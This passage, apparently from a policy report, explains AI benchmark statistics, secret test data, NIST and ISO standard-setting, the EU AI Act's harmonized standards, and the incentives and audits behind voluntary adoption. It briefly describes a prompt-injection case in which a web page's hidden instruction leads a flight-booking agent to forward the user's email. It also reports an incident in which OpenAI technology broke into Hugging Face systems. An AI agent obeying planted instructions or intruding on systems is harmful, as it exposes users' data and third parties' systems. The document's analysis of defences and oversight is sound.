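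The formula also assumes that each question provides separate information. If 20 questions all depend on the same laboratory procedure, a model that can apply the procedure may get all 20 right, and the true margin will be wider than 3.8 points. The margin does not cover mistakes in the answer key or a test that measures the wrong thing. The US center and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory have published NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of such tests. NIST's *New Report* describes it as helping to make benchmark results more valid.

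Combining several tests into one verdict is harder. In April 2026 the US center evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports as its main result that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, the center used nine benchmarks in five areas and judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the strongest Chinese model. It scored about 200 points higher on the center's combined scale than Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model.

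The eight-month gap is the time between an American model reaching a given level and DeepSeek matching it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The center compared only publicly available models, so the result does not cover models that American or Chinese companies had built but not yet released.

Measuring the gap between models in months can also mislead. A Chinese model eight months behind the latest American one may be much less capable if American models are improving quickly, but the gap may make little practical difference if progress slows. The figure also depends on which nine benchmarks the center chose, and a model could be a year behind at one task and level at another. An official deciding whether an agency may use DeepSeek V4 Pro would learn more from its score on each benchmark.

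The center's mandate is another reason to look at the separate scores, because it includes both assessing Chinese models and promoting American dominance in AI standards. An earlier NIST report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", and warned that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. Adoption, however, is little evidence of how well or safely a model works. The choice of what to measure partly reflects the center's political task, though none of this suggests that its measurements are wrong. Anyone can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests that use public questions.

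Changing a test makes it harder to compare results over time. In an evaluation it released in December 2025, the center measured how far models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points by calculating the average percentage of those points that appeared in a model's answers. NIST (2025) cautioned that readers could not directly compare these scores with those in the earlier DeepSeek report, because the center had since enlarged its set of questions. A larger set probably makes for a better test, but to see a trend, the center would have to run the older models again on the new questions.

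### Why the questions stay secret

A test also becomes unreliable if its questions are made public, since models can learn the answers in training. Fenkell told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on those tests than on similar questions they haven't seen. Scale therefore keeps the DualChem questions private.

Test questions that leak into a model's training data can inflate its score. Suppose a model answers 300 of 600 questions correctly, a score of 50%, and 60 of the questions then leak. If those 60 are typical, the model could already answer 30 of them. If it now answers all 60 correctly, its total rises to 330, or 55%.

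That five-point rise is larger than the test's margin of error, which is 4.0 points for a score of 50%, so anyone looking at the score would probably conclude that the model had become better at chemistry. The model would also appear to beat a rival that scored 53% without having seen any leaked questions. A longer test would not help. With 6,000 questions the margin would fall to about 1.3 points, but if a tenth of them leaked, the score would still rise by five points and would look even more convincing.

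Leaks also help weaker models more. A model that scores 67% has fewer wrong answers to correct, so the same leak raises its score only to about 70%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 17 points to about 15, although neither has become better at chemistry. A leak makes models look more dangerous than they are on a test of dangerous abilities, and better than they are on a test of useful ones. On tests of useful abilities, this gives developers an incentive not to look too hard for leaks.

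On 27 July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program built around keeping test data secret. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it separately from the US center as a testbed, a facility equipped for repeatable tests. In the first three tasks, models analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). Some bills in Congress propose further testbeds.

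Data providers give NIST a dataset that nobody else can obtain and a useful task to perform on it, and model providers submit models for NIST to test. The data providers learn how well leading models do on their problem without running a test themselves. The model providers can compare their model with others on the same data and by the same measures. According to its overview of the program (NIST, 2026), NIST withholds the data to prevent models from training on the test and to allow the use of data that the owners would not want to publish.

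The program launched with only three tests and results from a single model, which limits what it can show. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests eventually, but says the schedule depends on its own capacity and on how many outsiders take part. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. For example, a model that recognizes patterns in images of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor structures, may do badly on medical scans.

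Keeping the test questions secret also depends on where the model runs. If NIST or an institute runs the model on its own computers, the questions stay there. Many of the leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the testers have to send their questions to the developer and trust it not to store them or train on them. OpenMined, a partner of the US center, develops software that lets one party compute with another's data without seeing it. Such tools could in principle protect both the questions and the model, although running a large model this way may be slow or expensive.

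The need for held-out test data conflicts with the plans in Congress to release more federal data, because a dataset loses most of its value as a test once an agency publishes it. Taking the data down doesn't restore that value, since others will have copies. The agency therefore has to decide before publication whether a dataset is more valuable for training or for testing.

The obvious compromise is to split the data. An agency with a large archive of satellite images could publish most of it for training and give the rest to AITE. It could also hold back only the newest images, which no existing model can have seen, and publish them a year or two later when newer ones replace them. Splitting works best for large collections that keep growing. A small set of expert questions like DualChem is harder to split, because each question released for training leaves one fewer for the test.

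Secrecy also stops other chemists from looking for mistakes in the questions and stops a developer that disputes a low score from checking the answer key. Scale's use of expert reviewers reduces this problem but does not remove it. A testing body could let a few independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish a small sample and replace it with new questions. Either option would cost much less than writing a new test after a leak.

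### Deciding what to publish

An institute can publish a useful result without publishing the test. AISI reported how often each model succeeded on Zero Energy, how long it took and what it cost. It also disclosed that it had switched off the safeguards. Without that disclosure, readers could easily have thought the result applied to the public product. These numbers show that the threat has grown without showing readers how to break into a network.

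AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgment that both newer models met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the rating OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra at launch. The public therefore did not have to rely on the developer's word alone. The National Cyber Security Centre used the report's findings to urge organizations to reassess their defenses.

AISI published on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, so customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the findings. Publishing earlier might have revealed a company's plans or a weakness that the developer was still fixing. An institute that discloses such confidential information may not get the next model early, because its access depends on the developer's goodwill.

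NIST has committed to a public AITE leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores, including those for recognizing quantum dots, along with the measures used and the uncertainty in the results. Participants therefore know before submitting a model that its results will be published. The US center's assessments, which include findings about weapons and cyberattacks, have no comparable guarantee of publication. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing them, so they come out only when the administration allows it.

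## How a voluntary AI standard is written

Advice on testing AI models and managing their risks can take the form of a NIST guideline or a voluntary consensus standard. Guidelines tend to be quicker to write, but a new administration can have NIST rewrite them, while no single government can change a consensus standard.

### How NIST wrote its risk framework

Congress asked for the AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began in July 2021 with a request for information, in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting anything, and finished the framework 18 months later.

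| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | Request for information, with answers due by 15 September after an extension |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop, online |
| 14 December 2021 | Concept paper, open for comment until 25 January |
| March 2022 | First draft, open for comment until 29 April; second workshop on 29–31 March |
| August 2022 | Second draft, with a draft "playbook" of practical suggestions |
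| October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

NIST used the feedback from each step in the next. The concept paper drew on the answers to the request and on the October workshop. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting, reported that the second draft drew on comments on the first and on the March workshop.

NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organizations. Its own staff decided what to do with them, and nobody outside the agency had a vote, although NIST (2021) called the process "consensus-driven". NIST published the comments, so anyone can compare what a particular company asked for with the final text.

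The first part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains how to think about AI risks and lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security and fairness. The second part divides the work of managing risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to flag suspicious scans, for example, would govern by deciding who answers for the software's mistakes, and map by working out which patients the software might serve badly. It would measure by testing the error rate on its own scans, and manage by deciding whether to use the software and when to switch it off.

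NIST left each organization to set its own tolerance for risk, within applicable laws, and did not specify an acceptable error rate. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) cautions that the recommended actions are not a checklist. This flexibility probably made the text easier for 240 organizations to accept. But two hospitals could both follow the framework faithfully and tolerate very different error rates, and an auditor would have little basis for faulting either one.

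There was also a scientific reason for leaving the limits open. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts did not agree on how to measure AI risks and warned that laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use.

### Keeping the framework up to date

OpenAI released ChatGPT after NIST had finished its workshops and less than two months before version 1.0 came out. NIST published a supplement on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) on 26 July 2024. Adapting the framework to these systems took as long as writing the original.

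NIST calls such supplements "profiles", and they let it update its advice without reopening the whole framework. In April 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced another, then only a concept note, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Even a supplement can go through several rounds of drafting, as with a related cybersecurity profile that adds AI to a different NIST framework. *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight* reports that NIST released a preliminary draft of that profile in December 2025 and allowed 45 days for comments before it would write what it calls the initial public draft.

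On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft of the full successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The title uses the government's new term for AI, and NIST has kept the four functions. Since 2023 NIST's rule has been to change the first digit of the version number only for a major revision, so the agency considers this more than a change of terminology. Readers can tell little about the extent of the revision from the names of the functions, because most of the advice in version 1.0 is in the categories and subcategories below them.

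In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had already told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In version 1.0, this instruction would most affect the passages on fairness, which call for managing harmful bias, and the mentions of harm to the environment. The president's staff can decide what a NIST draft should leave out before the public sees it and can comment on it.

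### Guidelines on testing and on AI agents

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads the work on the risk framework. The US center has concentrated on frontier models and how to test them, and published its early guidance in a series numbered AI 800. Three documents show how far the series has got:

- AI 800-1 advises developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models, including how to protect a model from theft and measure the risk before release. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025.
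- AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results.
- AI 800-3 is the report on the statistics of such tests.

AI 800-1 has made the slowest progress. Of the four AI documents that NIST issued on 26 July 2024 under President Biden's executive order, three were final and AI 800-1 was a draft, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reported. ExecutiveGov still listed AI 800-1 as a draft when it covered NIST's plans for AI security guidance in 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order, and the center's mandate had changed.

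NIST is also changing its numbering. Its report on attacks against AI systems was numbered AI 100-2 in the 2025 edition and is Special Publication 2400-102 in the draft of the 2026 edition.

That report is part of NIST's work on AI agents, systems that use tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks. Agents are open to attacks that hardly matter for a chatbot. For example, someone can hide an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page while booking a flight may follow it and forward the user's email. In January 2026 the US center asked the public for information on securing agents. In February it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and open protocols and researches agents' security and identity.

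The draft edition of the attack report, released on 9 November, has a new index of attacks on agents, and NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, presents the report as a common vocabulary for later standards and practice guides. NIST also plans "overlays", which are closer to practical instructions. Each overlay selects the controls that suit a particular use of AI from NIST's existing catalogue of security controls. The planned uses include single agents and groups of agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*.

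NIST's work on agents is therefore still at an early stage. It is defining terms and collecting advice while companies are already selling agents that shop and send email. NIST also has yet to produce its guidance on accidents and attacks involving AI. More than 400 people attended its workshop on the subject in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which NIST published in November, presents the findings on what the guidance should cover. One of the next steps is to update NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents.

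### How ISO and IEC reach consensus

The most active international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical technology. Both parent organizations are private, and their members are national bodies with one vote per country. The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a non-profit organization that is not part of the government. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) reports that SC 42 had 39 participating members and 26 observing members in August 2024. Participating members take part in the work and must vote, while voting is optional for observing members.

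The committee does not set its own agenda. A member proposes a standard, and the other members decide whether there is enough demand for it. The main stages, under the two organizations' common rules, are these:

| Stage | What happens | Usual time for voting or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of participating members that vote must approve, and at least five must promise to take part | 12 weeks |
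| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | None fixed |
| Committee | Members comment, and the group revises until there is consensus | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national members may vote on the draft | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | – |

Consensus here means that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue and that the committee has tried to reconcile conflicting views, even if not everyone agrees. A committee can skip the committee stage, and it can skip the approval vote if the draft passed the enquiry and needs no technical changes.

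To pass the enquiry, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that give no technical reason. Suppose that 36 of SC 42's 39 participating members vote, 26 for and 10 against, while the other three abstain:

26 / 36 ≈ 72% of participating members in favor (at least 66.7% needed)

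10 / 36 ≈ 28% of all votes against (at most 25% allowed)

The draft meets the first condition but fails the second. If one country changes its vote from no to yes, the share against falls to 9/36, exactly 25%, and the draft passes. It would also pass if four observing members voted in favor, because the total would rise to 40 votes and 10/40 is 25%. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs the support of three-quarters of them, so ten of the 36 can block it.

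The voting and comment periods take at least 40 weeks if the committee uses every stage. Most of the remaining time goes on writing the draft and answering comments. Committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication, and ISO tells the public to expect about three years from first proposal to finished standard. Members normally review a standard every five years, but Fort notes that the committee can start a revision at any time.

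The two processes overlap, even though they have separate rules. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from an ISO/IEC terminology standard, and took its definition of risk management from ISO's general risk management standard. In 2023 it promised to keep aligning its framework with international standards. NIST gives its guidelines away, while ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling their standards.

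### Why American agencies prefer private standards

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where they can, instead of writing their own. Congress wanted to save money and to spare companies from making separate versions of a product for the government and everyone else. An agency may still use its own standard if the private one would be impractical or conflict with the law, but it has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president.

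OMB Circular A-119, revised in 2016, tells agencies how to apply the act. It defines a voluntary consensus body as one that is open to interested parties, keeps a balance between them, follows fair procedures, hears appeals and decides by consensus. The circular also encourages federal employees to participate in committees but warns them not to dominate.

The two texts make it likely that an agency that wants firm requirements for the AI it buys will look first for a consensus standard, though on many questions about frontier models it will not find one. Neither text requires a company to follow any standard or stops NIST from writing guidelines where no suitable standard exists.

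NIST's "zero drafts" project, which began as a pilot in 2025, is meant to fill that gap without replacing the private system. NIST chooses a topic, collects comments from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The body's members can rewrite or reject it. In 2025 NIST published outlines for two of these texts, one on documenting models and datasets and one on testing AI systems.

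Experts often start a standard from a blank page, so a zero draft can shorten the period before the first vote. It also allows comments from people who would never join a committee. The main drawback is a loss of neutrality, because whoever writes the first text decides which questions the others argue about. The US center's mandate includes American dominance of international AI standards, so foreign members have some reason to be wary of an American draft, though they can still vote it down.

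### Standards with legal effect in the European Union

In the EU, a private standard can help a company prove that it has obeyed the law. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, it requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical details. If the Commission accepts the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonized standard. A company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't.

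The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it has to show in some other way that its system is good enough, which usually costs more and carries more legal risk. In a March 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonized standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for keeping them behind a paywall.

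Existing international standards did not fully meet the Commission's needs. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI, helps an organization deal with risks to its own goals, while the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC therefore had to write much of the material themselves.

In May 2023, before the act became law, the Commission asked the two bodies for standards on ten subjects by April 2025. They missed that date. In October 2025 they allowed some drafts to skip the final vote if they passed the enquiry, hoping to have the main standards by the end of 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to comply before the standards explaining how to do so were available.

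In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties, arguing mainly that the standards were late. It wanted the duties to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Governments and the European Parliament preferred fixed dates. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The first duties would otherwise have applied six days later.

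The late standards were only part of the reason the timetable changed. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and many companies wanted lighter rules in any case. But the delay in committee gave opponents of the original timetable an argument that was hard to answer. NIST does not face this problem with its risk framework, because no federal duty on AI developers depends on when it is finished.

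### Three ways for institutes to take part

AI safety institutes cannot vote in ISO, because each country has only one member, its national standards body. Fort nevertheless thought the institutes had much to offer, because they employ technical experts, represent the public and already work with one another. Fort proposed three models for their involvement and suggested that governments could use all three, for different kinds of standard.

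| Model | Members | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied countries | Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared tests |
| United States and China | Possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Global | SC 42's members, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Terminology, and standards that let systems work together |

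In the first model, the institutes would write standards themselves and could later submit them to SC 42. A small group with similar values could agree quickly, but China and other countries left out might refuse to recognize the result. The second model would include China to build trust on a few basic practices. Fort admitted that American suspicion of China's role in standards bodies was the main obstacle, and that private talks would exclude companies, civil society and most other countries.

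The third model needs the least political effort. An institute would advise its country's standards body and might get one of its experts into an SC 42 working group. Fort rated this model lowest for expertise because the national members are general standards organizations. That seems a little harsh, since the experts they send often come from companies and universities that build AI. Fort's better criticism is that the national members depend on outsiders for their technical views and may end up speaking for industry.

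Events since 2024 have favored the third model. The first was based on the assumption that the allies wanted much the same from safety standards, but the US center now has orders to resist foreign regulation, and the institutes' network has narrowed its work to measurement. Safety thresholds, Fort's leading example for the allied countries, now look much harder to agree on than test methods.

A subject also needs enough basic research behind it before it can be standardized. Fort suggested using the global model to set shared methods for interpretability, the study of how an AI model produces its answers. But the same paper lists interpretability among the topics that NIST thought needed more basic research first. Though a worldwide vote would give such a standard legitimacy, it would not make the methods work.

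### Whether consensus is too slow

If a committee had spent three years standardizing the British institute's hardest network test, the newest models would have passed it long before the committee finished. Reviewing the standard only every five years would leave the outdated test in place even longer.

A common response to the concern that AI changes faster than standards can is that good standards cover things that change slowly. ISO/IEC 42001 directs organizations to assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct their mistakes, and most of that guidance applies however new the model is. Similarly, a testing standard could require testers to report how many attempts a model had, which tools it used and whether its safeguards were on, while letting them choose the tasks. This approach addresses the concern for management and reporting, but much less so for safety thresholds, which must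 specify a number that may become outdated as models change.

Standards bodies also have quicker options. ISO can publish a "publicly available specification", which needs approval from only a simple majority of the participating members that vote and is valid for a limited time. Companies can use it while the committee works on a full standard, though they have less assurance that most countries support it.

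Guidelines can keep pace with AI better than formal standards can, but only if the agency revises them regularly. NIST has issued or drafted editions of its report on attacks against AI systems for both 2025 and 2026. Its comment periods can also be much shorter than ISO's, with 39 days for the attack report compared with 12 weeks for an ISO enquiry. Yet AI 800-1 went through two drafts in six months and then stalled, more because of politics than because of the speed of the process. A government that wants dependable rules may therefore prefer a standard that takes longer to write but survives an election.

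### Who has time to sit on the committees

Writing a standard takes years of meetings, and most participants' employers pay for their time. A large company can assign several people to the work, while a university researcher or a consumer group may manage one meeting in five. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that just over half the members of the European committee drafting the AI Act standards worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten for civil society organizations. These figures are easy to check because they are counts of members' employers.

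The rule of one vote per country gives some protection, because no company can vote in ISO. A company can still influence the national committees that decide how their countries vote, and a multinational can do so in many countries at once. In 2007 the joint ISO/IEC committee on information technology, of which SC 42 is now a part, voted on a Microsoft document format. In Sweden, many of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee shortly before its decision, after a Microsoft employee had offered some of them marketing support. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

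The format failed that year because it missed both thresholds, with only 53% of participating members in favor and 26% of all votes against. After changes to the text, it passed in 2008 with 75% of participating members in favor and 14% of all votes against. The case shows that the two thresholds can delay a powerful company's proposal, and that a company can try to change a country's vote for little money.

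Companies belong on these committees because they hold much of the knowledge of how to test a frontier model, and a standard that ignored it might be unworkable. Problems arise when no other member can tell whether a requirement is technically difficult or just inconvenient for the companies. A safety institute could help, as Fort argued, because it tests models itself and doesn't sell them. The British institute has the expertise, although Fort noted that it would need a wider mandate to work on standards. The US center has the mandate, but it is also instructed to defend American companies against burdensome rules abroad, so other countries may not see it as a neutral adviser.

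Funding would also help public-interest groups take part in writing standards. The EU already pays for organizations that represent consumers, workers and environmental interests in this work, and the United States has no comparable program for AI. NIST's open comment periods are a partial substitute, since writing one letter costs far less than attending three years of meetings. A consumer group can influence a zero draft by commenting, but once the draft reaches a standards body, the group needs a representative in the meetings to defend the changes it obtained.

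## How voluntary standards come to be adopted

NIST and ISO can't make companies follow NIST's risk framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A company adopts one when it expects the benefits to exceed the cost. Most of those benefits depend on customers, insurers, government buyers and other outsiders who have something the company wants.

Consider an imaginary firm that sells software for screening job applicants. Following a standard would cost it 10, in whatever unit it uses for money, and a better reputation would bring in 4:

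4 − 10 = −6

The firm declines. Then a state government announces that it will buy such software only from firms that follow the standard, and the firm values that business at 8:

4 + 8 − 10 = 2

The firm now adopts the standard, although no law requires it to. The purchasing condition has this effect only if it is worth more than 6. If the firm expected only an even chance of winning the contract, the condition would be worth 4 and the firm would still not adopt the standard.

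The condition also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose the firm can falsely claim to follow the standard at a cost of 1. If nobody checks, it gains 4 + 8 − 1 = 11, compared with 2 if it follows the standard. Now suppose the buyer catches half of all false claims, and a firm that it catches gets neither benefit and pays a penalty of 10. That firm ends up with −1 − 10 = −11, so a false claim is worth 0 on average and following the standard pays better. A buyer that wants firms to follow a standard therefore has to pay for checks as well as set the condition.

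### Reputation, customers and insurers

Some firms adopt a standard without anyone insisting on it. In June 2025 Workday, which sells personnel software, announced that outside assessors had certified it against ISO/IEC 42001 and confirmed that it followed NIST's risk framework. No law required either step, but corporate customers often question vendors about how they manage AI, and a vendor can answer many of their questions with a certificate. Such claims carry some legal weight because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers.

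A large customer can also make a standard a condition of doing business. Microsoft's security and privacy rules, for instance, require some suppliers of AI systems to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard binds these suppliers only through their contracts. A supplier that breaks its contract may lose the customer or have to pay damages, but no regulator gets involved, and outsiders rarely learn of the breach.

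Insurers could encourage firms to adopt a standard by charging less to those that follow it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, wrote its own standard for AI agents and offers insurance tied to certification against it. This arrangement is private and affects only firms that want the insurance.

Other insurers are avoiding the risk instead. Since January 2026, American insurers that use the standard policy wording sold by the data company Verisk have been able to add clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives a firm no reason to adopt a standard unless doing so would restore the cover. To offer a discount confidently, an insurer would need to know that firms following the standard have fewer or cheaper accidents, and there are few claims so far to learn this from.

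### Government buyers

The best-documented case of a government using its purchasing power to get a standard adopted comes from cybersecurity. In 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a guideline on how organizations outside the government should protect sensitive federal information. The Defense Department wrote it into contracts and gave its suppliers until the end of 2017 to comply. For years it mostly let them assess their own compliance.

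The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, shows how self-assessment can go wrong. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 for compliance with the guideline, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct its report until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The Defense Department's inspector general had already found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the security measures in their contracts.

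In November 2025 the department began phasing in a rule that requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win work. These companies must follow the guideline or give up defense contracts. In December 2025 Congress told the department to also develop security requirements for the AI systems it buys.

Civilian agencies have no comparable rule that makes AI vendors follow NIST's risk framework. The White House budget office's April 2025 instructions require agencies to test AI systems before using them for decisions with serious effects on people, and to manage the risks. An agency may ask a vendor for help with this, and a vendor that already follows the framework will find it easier to provide, but this is a much weaker incentive than the one in defense contracts.

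### State laws that reward or cite a framework

Texas offers firms some legal protection for following a framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems developed with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully, among other things. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

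The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what counts as compliance by revising the profile, without a vote of the state legislature. The White House has already told NIST to remove some subjects from the risk framework, so a president can influence the terms of a defense under state law.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring many companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to run a risk management program. It named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as models. A company that found and corrected a violation could also have used its compliance with either document as a defense.

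That act never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, with compliance due from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the replacement as narrower. Its start is also uncertain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state had suspended enforcement as of October because of a lawsuit xAI brought against the earlier act. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups have also pressed the attorney general to revisit the proposed rules, partly because they have so little time to prepare.

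A company that adopted NIST's framework to earn the 2024 act's defense did the work but never got that protection. Other companies may hesitate the next time a state offers a similar benefit, because it has to seem likely to last to justify several years of work.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer can decide how closely to follow any particular standard, but if it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The risk is that developers will commit to less in their frameworks to avoid penalties.

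Lawsuits can also push companies to adopt voluntary standards, because American courts often treat industry standards as evidence of what a careful company would do. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over an incident in which its technology broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company at risk of being sued may want a record showing that it followed a recognized standard, although this would not guarantee that it wins.

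### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

A company seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001 first decides which products and offices the certificate should cover. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. The standard's annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company has to state which ones it uses and explain why it leaves out the rest.

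An outside auditor assesses the company in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the documents and decides whether the company is ready for the second. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If the policy requires a risk assessment before each launch, for example, the auditor may pick several launches and ask for the assessments. The company has to correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

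Private firms, not ISO, certify organizations, and national accreditation bodies check that those firms are competent. The 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what a firm needs to know and do before it audits AI management.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which was evidence that the company had a working system for managing AI risks. The certificate did not measure how well Anthropic's models could hack or how easily a user could get around their safeguards. A company could identify a serious danger, record it properly, decide to accept it and still pass the audit. For a frontier model, the certificate therefore can't replace tests like those the British institute runs.

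Workday's certificate shows the same limit for ordinary business software. In May 2025, a month before the company announced the certificate, a federal judge in California let a lawsuit over its screening tools proceed as a collective action. The plaintiffs allege that the tools discriminate against older applicants. The certificate does not settle that question, because the auditors examined how Workday manages AI, not whether its tools reject too many applicants over 40.

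### Who should choose and pay the auditor

A company that wants a certificate chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope for repeat business. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to developers. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, and some of the money would help new auditing firms enter the market.

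Garcia and Singh overlook the British institute and the US center when they write that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors the developers select. Neither body, however, could audit every company that builds or uses AI.

The proposal would also be stricter than the financial audits it is modeled on. In the United States, a public board oversees the auditors of listed companies, but each company still picks its own. Good evidence from another field supports taking that choice away. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally hired the auditors who measured their pollution.

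The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The better audits also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone contributed. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgment about whether a developer has adequate safeguards. A clearinghouse for AI would need tests that a second auditor could repeat, which is one reason to link it to the evaluation methods the institutes are developing.

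The proposal's larger weakness is that participation would be voluntary. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out and save the fee. In the example of the screening firm, someone would still have to supply the extra 8, perhaps a government that bought only from participating companies. The clearinghouse would also be open to political influence, because it would need direct government oversight and, as Garcia and Singh argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent. Leaving the audits to private firms would reduce the president's influence over the results without removing it.

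The draft Great American AI Act provides for licensed auditors. Mills reports that California enacted SB 813 in 2026. The version introduced in 2025 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits.

### The White House Accord

The largest current experiment in voluntary auditing began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the draft. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

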